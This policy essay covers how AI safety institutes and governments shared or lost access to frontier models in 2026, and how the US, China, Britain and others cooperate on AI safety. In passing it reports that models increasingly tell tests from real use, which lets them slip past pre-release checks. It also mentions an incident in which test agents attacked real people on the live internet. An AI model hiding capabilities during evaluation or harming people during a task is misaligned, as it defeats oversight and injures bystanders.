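Suppose UK AISI tests whether an unreleased model could attack the computers that control water treatment plants. It can share with every member of the Network its general method, such as how many attempts to allow and when to read transcripts. The Network's July 2026 guidance contains advice of this kind. UK AISI can also share its testing software, as it has with Inspect.

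The simulated plant and the prompts that made the model perform best fall in the gray area. An Australian tester could use them to check the British result, but a criminal could use the same prompts against a real plant. UK AISI might therefore share both with only a few hubs that have good security.

A score of six successes in ten attempts is high-trust information before the model's release, because it could help the developer's competitors. After release, the score falls in the gray area, and UK AISI could publish it while keeping the transcripts private.

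If the model discovered an unknown flaw in a real type of controller during one attempt, Thurnherr's method would keep the finding out of the Network. The manufacturer would need to know first so that it could fix the flaw, and Britain could warn Canada through the Five Eyes channels in their renewed partnership. But Kenya, which belongs to the Network but not the Five Eyes, might use the same controller. Britain could tell Kenyan officials to install the manufacturer's update promptly, and it could explain the flaw to them later.

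The method is weak in this case because officials stop weighing how much a partner would benefit once they decide that a leak would be dangerous, even though the partner may badly need the finding. The method works better as a default for routine information than as a rule for emergencies.

Thurnherr also pointed out that more sharing isn't always better, since hubs that all use the same methods can all miss the same problem. She warned that the British and American hubs could lose their privileged access to information. She treated the two hubs as similarly placed because both countries had frontier AI companies. But most of the models that UK AISI tests come from American companies, which gives the US government a say over what the institute can test.

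### How Washington tightened control in 2026

UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing in April 2026. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Within weeks, American officials were planning an order to let intelligence and other agencies review models, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a separate plan that would have required the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments.

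The first big restriction came on 12 June, when Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The administration cited national security and a possible way around the models' safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying. The administration allowed access again after weeks of negotiations.

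Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Soon afterwards, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that both companies would need explicit government approval for their partner lists. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies' participation was voluntary.

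In August, Britain's Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest AI models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. That month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique", as quoted in ITPro's *Reports*.

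### The access dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a set of American organisations, but not to UK AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

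The news became public about a week later. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. The decision alarmed people in the British government and the institute, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. According to Minval Politika's retelling of the Financial Times' story, some officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model.

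On 23 September the British foreign secretary told the UN Security Council that UK AISI was working "hand in glove with the United States" (FCDO, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The next day Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. CNA said Politico's sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

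In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) traces the request to Cairncross's office, the Office of the National Cyber Director. The senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official also said it was "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

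The security argument is reasonable, because if a model can find flaws in American networks, the government will want to fix those flaws before more people can use the model. UK AISI's July 2026 tests, in which agents attacked real people on the live internet, also give the US a reason to be cautious about foreign testers, though the official did not mention the tests. The claim about policy is less convincing, because the request about GPT-5.6, made only three months earlier, was apparently the first of its kind.

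Britain publicly played down the dispute. In a statement quoted by Business Standard, the British government said that UK AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and with OpenAI and Anthropic. It added that no country could tackle the risks alone, and did not criticise the request.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Narayan said in a speech the next day that Britain had worked with the US and the companies to "retain access" for the institute (*Build machines that serve us*, The Tribune).

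### When access stopped and resumed

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's report on 24 September and The Telegraph's on 11 October. The dates of the actual decisions are less clear.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What follows about access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations | UK AISI lacked this model by then |
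| Same week | UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release | OpenAI was still sharing models |
| 24 September | Politico reported the White House request | The request had been made, on an unknown date |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reported the reversal | The US had changed its position, on an unknown date |
| 12 October | Narayan said tests of the latest models were under way | UK AISI had access to at least Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

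Anthropic's gap in sharing began by 1 September, 40 days before The Telegraph's report, and probably earlier, because pre-deployment testers need a model before its release. Any gap at OpenAI began after the test of GPT-6 Astra. ITPro linked the request to new models that the two companies had launched on 22 September, but that does not show when either company stopped sharing.

The date when access resumed is also unclear. Narayan named only one model, and it came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. He did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. The institute's December test of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards is clearer evidence that it could again examine OpenAI's strongest models.

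Press accounts also disagree about the cause. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the White House request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, and Politico reported that Anthropic seemed to be complying, but neither Anthropic nor Washington has confirmed it. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to models more widely. In a January answer recorded in Hansard, Narayan had already declined to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute was testing. Keeping this information private protects commercial secrets but makes it hard for Parliament to notice when testing stops.

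### What the dispute shows about depending on foreign companies

A hub in this position can test a model only if the developer is willing and the developer's government allows it. UK AISI had spent nearly three years earning the companies' trust, but that trust could not guarantee the White House's consent.

A law requiring companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain would solve only part of the problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over model access as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. Such a law would help when a developer is reluctant to share a model. If the US government forbade the test, however, the company would have to break one country's rules or stay out of the British market. A company that never offers a model in Britain, as Anthropic chose at first with Mythos 5.1, might not need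 to comply. The committee noted that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the US or China, beyond Britain's reach.

Britain instead relied on diplomacy. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan credited talks at the UN and a gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland, where AI leaders met King Charles. The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying. Few governments could arrange all this. A smaller hub that lost access to an American model would probably have to wait for the model's public release.

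How much a hub would lose by waiting depends on how widely the developer releases the model. If the developer releases it widely a few weeks later, the hub can still test it, though too late to warn anyone before launch. If the developer restricts it to American partners, the hub might have to wait until open-weight models catch up, which UK AISI has estimated takes 4 to 7 months for cyber skills. The planned American review would not stop open-weight models from catching up, because it covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

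The dispute also weakens Prime Minister Andy Burnham's claim that Britain can be an "honest broker" between nations on AI. He wants one set of global principles and standards, but Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". If Britain pushes too hard for such rules, its testers could lose access. Nothing suggests that Washington has threatened this, but British officials may take the possibility into account.

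Narayan told Bloomberg that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on someone else's technology. In his speech of 12 October, he said he would not accept a future in which Britain depended on technologies "it cannot understand or control", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.

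### A role beyond early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November 2026 that UK AISI should prepare for a time when it can't count on early access. They want it to help build a British assurance industry of firms that check AI systems for customers. These firms already employ thousands of people in Britain and add more than £1 billion a year to its economy.

Firms could save money by building their tests on Inspect, which would also give the institute influence over how they work. The institute could also write requirements for "sovereign assurance", which means testing by domestic firms for uses such as critical national infrastructure. Britain's accreditation service could certify the firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri admit that this would take the institute beyond its current role in security research and require a political decision.

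They also propose that the institute develop a research programme with ARIA on neglected problems such as AI verification. Another candidate is technology for identifying AI agents and tracing their actions, which would have been useful after the July incident. They argue that Britain suits this work because UK AISI does not belong to either AI superpower.

Both proposals would give the institute work that a foreign government could not easily stop. Inspect doesn't depend on access to unreleased models, and much of the research could use open-weight ones. But the government founded the institute mainly so that ministers would know what the next frontier model can do, and they wouldn't learn that from either proposal. Assurance firms would also need access to models, and tracing tools would be widely useful only if developers built them into their agents.

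The proposals would also compete for staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical team and say the institute should avoid becoming a research funder, although it already funds research through the Alignment Project.

### Security cooperation outside the hubs

On 15 November 2026, two days before Cavanaugh and Camilleri published their proposals, the US State Department led the signing of the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an initiative that the Trump administration launched in 2025 to secure the supply of technology needed to build AI. The United Arab Emirates signed, according to The National, and Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the UK were also present.

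The declaration's participants agreed to safeguard sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure in AI supply chains. They want to prevent theft, illicit transfers and purchases by hostile actors that would bring a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The agreement covers goods, software, materials and knowledge. A hub's work could affect some of these, for example when testers study how to protect model weights, but the published account of the declaration gives the hubs no role.

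Diplomats can agree on what to protect without testing a model, so it makes sense for them to lead this work. Pax Silica's membership also differs from the Network's. Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the UK work with the US in both. Canada, the EU, France and Kenya belong to the Network but were not among the Pax Silica participants named at the signing. India, Israel, Qatar and the UAE took part in Pax Silica without being members of the Network.

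The two kinds of cooperation could still conflict if governments count test methods or research findings as knowledge to protect. A hub may then have to ask whether it can send them to a Network partner outside the declaration. The State Department's summary does not settle this, so the hubs would be wise to get an explicit exemption for ordinary safety research.

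## How scientific coordination reaches beyond allied governments

China backed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 but does not belong to the Network, and neither do most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Scientists from these countries still work with colleagues from the UK, the EU and the US on projects that need no secret information. They summarise existing research together and agree on which problems to study next. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments also opened a new dialogue on AI risks, and Britain began seeking a wider agreement through the G20.

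### A shared account of the evidence

The governments at Bletchley asked for what became the International AI Safety Report. Its second full edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 people wrote it, led by Yoshua Bengio as chair and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then combined these drafts and sent them to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers considered the comments but had full discretion over the text, so a government could object to a finding but not remove it.

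China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia each nominated a panel member. The United States is not on the published list, though it took part in the interim edition of May 2024, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Even without official American backing, the 2026 edition drew many of its writers and reviewers from American universities and companies.

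UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat, and nine of its 14 named staff work for UK AISI. British officials therefore do much of the organising, but the writers alone decide the content.

The writers make no specific policy recommendations, and the panel gives only technical feedback. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same text. For example, the 2026 edition warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so pre-release tests could miss dangerous capabilities. Two ministers could accept this finding even if one concluded that hubs need more money and the other that nobody should rely on the hubs' tests.

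However, ministers get little direct help with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts too early, it may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, people may go unprotected. A yearly report also dates quickly, and some of its figures are a poor guide by the time the next edition appears. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before.

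The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader scope than the International AI Safety Report. The panel follows a UN advisory body's proposal for a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the panel's work. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered.

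This split seems sensible. A UN panel has a stronger claim to represent countries with no AI industry, while Bengio's team works alongside people who test frontier models. Bucknall and colleagues warned that governments could skew either kind of assessment towards their national interests. The UN panel may face more of this pressure because it covers topics such as human rights and fairness, on which governments disagree more than on a model's test scores.

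### An agreed list of research problems

Singapore's government brought scientists together in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on what safety researchers should study. That July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the results of the later meeting as the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

The list of contributors includes staff from UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and the Japanese and South Korean hubs, but nobody from the American hub. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, as did Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Four of the 14 steering committee members work at Tsinghua University in Beijing or at research institutes in Shanghai, so Chinese scientists helped set the agenda as well as comment on it.

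The writers started from the 2025 edition and updated it for a year in which companies deployed many more AI agents and misuse increased. The 2025 edition had three research areas:

- **Risk assessment** covers tests of what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm. One priority is a test that still works when the model knows it is being tested.
- **Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it and check that it works as specified. For example, researchers could filter weapons knowledge out of a model's training data.
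- **Control** covers ways to monitor a system after deployment and intervene. It includes the problem of checking AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

The 2026 edition made societal resilience a fourth area because prevention was failing too often. Research on resilience includes faster repair of software flaws, shared reporting of serious incidents and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It matters most for open-weight models, because once anyone can download a dangerous model, society has to be able to withstand its misuse. The 2026 edition estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

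The other big addition is a companion report on managing the risks of agents, which sets out ten principles. They include least privilege, meaning that an agent gets only the access it needs, and interruptibility, meaning that people can stop it. For each principle, the report compares rules from the US, China, Singapore and the EU. It also draws on leading developers' practices. UK AISI's live-internet incident that July showed why least privilege matters.

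The consensus is a useful guide to what experts in rival countries take seriously, but it is less useful for deciding what to fund. It covers bioweapons, child abuse images, mental health, agents in the economy and loss of control, and a funder with a limited budget would still have to choose among them. Some of these problems also need more than research. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

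The agreement between the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Bengio chaired the report and sat on the steering committee for the consensus, and several other researchers worked on both, so the two documents are likely to have the same oversights.

### What rivals could safely work on together

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argued that rivals often share an interest in safety research, citing a 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues. Bucknall's team asked which kinds of research a government could share with a rival without harming its own security.

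In the early 1960s, during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. To cooperate across similar rivalries, AI researchers would need to find projects with the same two features.

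Bucknall and colleagues distinguished coordination, in which governments pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. For example, two countries can coordinate by adopting the same definition of an AI incident. Collaboration, such as two hubs testing a model together, requires more trust.

The paper weighs four risks. Safety research can make AI more capable in general. Training models on human feedback, for instance, made them more useful as well as better behaved. Safety research can also help a rival catch up, expose national secrets or give a hostile partner an opening for sabotage. The table summarises how these risks apply to four areas of research.

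| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of secrets | Openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely for most methods | Low if they only confirm facts that both sides know | Possible, for example about chips or data centres | Hidden backdoors, which open development could reveal |
| Shared protocols | Low | Minimal | Low if they avoid security topics | No direct access to systems, but states may shape standards to suit themselves |
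| Testing and research infrastructure | Possible, because the same tools can improve AI | Limited, because partners can watch a shared system | Possible if it builds on national facilities | High, through backdoors or misuse of computing power |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible, because testers share ways to get the best from a model | High for cyber skills, low for bias | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint tests |

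Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means confirming a claim, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. A good verification method would let a foreign inspector confirm this without learning how the model works. An evaluation, by contrast, is meant to discover something new, which might include how to make the model better at hacking.

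Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents or standards for protecting model weights. They mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak.

The judgement is a reasonable starting point, but the areas differ less than they first appear to, so a government would do better to assess each project than to rule out a whole area. An inspector who visits a data centre to verify a claim could also learn how its security works. Some infrastructure is already public, such as Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, which Bucknall and colleagues thought unlikely to expose anything sensitive. They also thought rivals could safely cooperate on evaluations of bias or false content.

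The paper also leaves out the benefits of cooperation, as its authors acknowledged. A protocol that records existing practice is safe to share but changes little. Joint tests of whether models can help build weapons would be riskier but might be much more useful.

### China's safety bodies and their foreign contacts

China has several organisations that do some of the work of a hub. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) studies AI risks and how to govern them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published voluntary safety commitments that 17 companies had signed by 2024. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, had a seat on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee, and several people from the lab contributed to the paper.

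In November 2026 Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The conference holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen, eastern China. Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the report, along with the British Standards Institution, Sri Lanka's computer emergency response team and the intergovernmental group Smart Africa. The listed contributors include no foreign government hub and no leading American AI developer.

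One assessment examined how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by the end of August 2026. Most had set up suitable institutions but were weaker at technical testing and at checking whether companies kept their commitments. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed secret arrangements.

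They also recommended testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, which is close to what British testers and many American companies already do. The Chinese-led team put crime, false information and attacks on critical systems among the most pressing concerns, and considered the triggers of a catastrophe poorly understood. UK AISI's directors, by contrast, wrote to Burnham the same month that they worried most about AI systems that design their successors. The two groups could still agree on many tests, because both worry about models that can break into a power network.

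Most foreign contact with Chinese bodies is through scholars. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American researchers co-wrote more AI safety papers with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country from 2017 on, although most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. Hub staff also meet Chinese scientists in Singapore, whose government belongs to the Network. These contacts are inexpensive and survive political disputes fairly well, but scholars cannot commit a ministry to reporting incidents.

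Technical standards for AI agents are another possible area of cooperation. At the Wuzhen summit, Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an International Telecommunication Union initiative on digital identity, told Global Times that Chinese, American and European developers could work on protocols that let their agents interact securely (*What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, 2026). The newspaper is owned by the Chinese state and has an interest in showing that cooperation is possible, but it also reported that, days before the summit, the US government had ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Shared protocols may be workable despite such restrictions because two companies can follow the same protocol without using each other's models.

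### The US–China dialogue

US and Chinese officials first held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

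On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during that round of trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

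Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel at their Washington summit days later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, used the White House's name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the term "artificial intelligence" and said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The two names don't seem to reflect different plans.

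An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by mistake. Chinese officials might suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick call could reassure them. But Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff. Triolo suggested these staff could work through existing safety institutions, which would give the hubs a role.

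Even when a channel is well staffed, the government receiving a call has to decide whether to believe it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that the researcher Christopher LaRoche called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but questioned how either side could show that no deliberate attack was under way. Methods for verifying what an agent did and who had instructed it would make the calls more credible.

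On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI "under human control", according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

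The military agreement goes further than the one on nuclear weapons because it covers other operations too. But "major" is open to interpretation, and Bessent described no way for either country to check that the other complies.

United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, reported on 21 November that the two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round. Both mainly handle economic matters, and China's commerce ministry placed that round within the trade talks. This link to trade gives the dialogue senior attention, but the dialogue could also stall over tariffs, as the British–American technology deal did in 2025.

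Leaving chips out of the discussion probably helped the two sides agree, but the dispute over them continued. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent also said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

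So far the record supports about half of Bucknall and colleagues' judgement. The US and China have made the most progress on protocols, such as the incident channel and the planned exchange of testing practice. The exchange concerns evaluations, which Bucknall's team thought harder, but officials can compare their procedures without testing a model together. Verification has lagged, although the team rated it an easier area. One likely reason is that governments have little use for verification methods until they have made a promise worth checking. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Scientists could develop the methods anyway, to have them ready if the politics change.

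### Countries without a well-funded hub

Countries with small AI budgets face many of the same risks as rich ones, though their people use AI less. Bengio and colleagues estimated that adoption was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with over 50% in some countries. The government of a country with few AI users and no AI companies has little reason to build a large testing team and little influence over the companies whose models its citizens use.

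Kenya is the Network's only African member. Like Nigeria and Rwanda, it also nominated an expert to the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. But Network membership doesn't give Kenya early access to models or a team large enough to repeat other hubs' tests.

One proposal is for a shared African AI safety institute, which could let several governments split the cost of scarce specialists and test models in languages that developers neglect. It could begin cheaply with open-weight models and free software such as Inspect. A small team might cost roughly as much as Australia's hub, which has a budget of about US$5 million a year. The governments would still have to agree on a host country, steady funding and which languages come first. Like UK AISI, the institute would also have trouble getting access to closed models.

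Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that he was opening up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries to help keep frontier models safe, according to 10 Downing Street. He did not say which countries could apply or what they would get. The Budget included £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but the announcement set none of it aside for foreign partners.

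UK AISI could most easily help by offering training and advice, such as teaching testers to read transcripts, build sandboxes and spot faulty tasks. Sharing results for unreleased models or sparing many staff from its own tests would be harder. A few long visits to one regional institute would probably achieve more than short courses for dozens of governments.

China is courting many of the same countries. In July 2026 Xi offered to help developing nations strengthen their AI capabilities and later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices".

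The two offers could work well together, because China is offering models and computing power and Britain is offering knowledge of how to test models. A health ministry in East Africa could download a Chinese model and use British methods to check whether it gives safe medical advice in Swahili, without needing permission from either government.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact would reach further than anything the Network can agree on. Burnham has proposed four guardrails:

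- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. These should show whether the guardrails can work in practice. A requirement to report incidents quickly, for example, means little until someone defines an incident, sets a deadline and decides who receives the report. A good standard would also show how a developer can prove that people can stop its agents.

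The leaders' summit that could approve the compact is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act, The Straits Times reported. His view is consistent with UK AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every five months. At that rate, it will have grown about fivefold by the summit.

Trump is the biggest obstacle. On 19 November, 11 days before Burnham set out his plan, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control or stifle" AI. A compact without the US would leave out most of the leading developers. For the US to join, Trump would have to accept independent checks on companies that his administration treats as a national asset.

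His position is less fixed than the speech suggests. That same day, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He also agreed with Xi on human control of military AI and on a channel for reporting incidents. He seems to object mainly to rules an international body could impose on American companies, and less to promises he negotiates himself.

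Burnham therefore has a better chance of winning agreement on human control and incident reporting than on independent checks. Trump and Xi have already accepted narrow versions of both, and neither measure requires a new global regulator. Independent checks matter more to the hubs, because they could give testers a claim to access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Britain could first ask the G20 to adopt a common reporting form and a shared definition of an incident, and let countries that want independent checks sign up to them separately.

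UK AISI could also make the standards more likely to be adopted by asking others to help write them. Chinese officials have little reason to adopt a text drafted entirely in London, and American officials may suspect it is disguised regulation. The Singapore meetings have already brought together British testers, American companies and Chinese scientists to agree on principles for managing agents, so they would be a good place to test a draft before the leaders meet.
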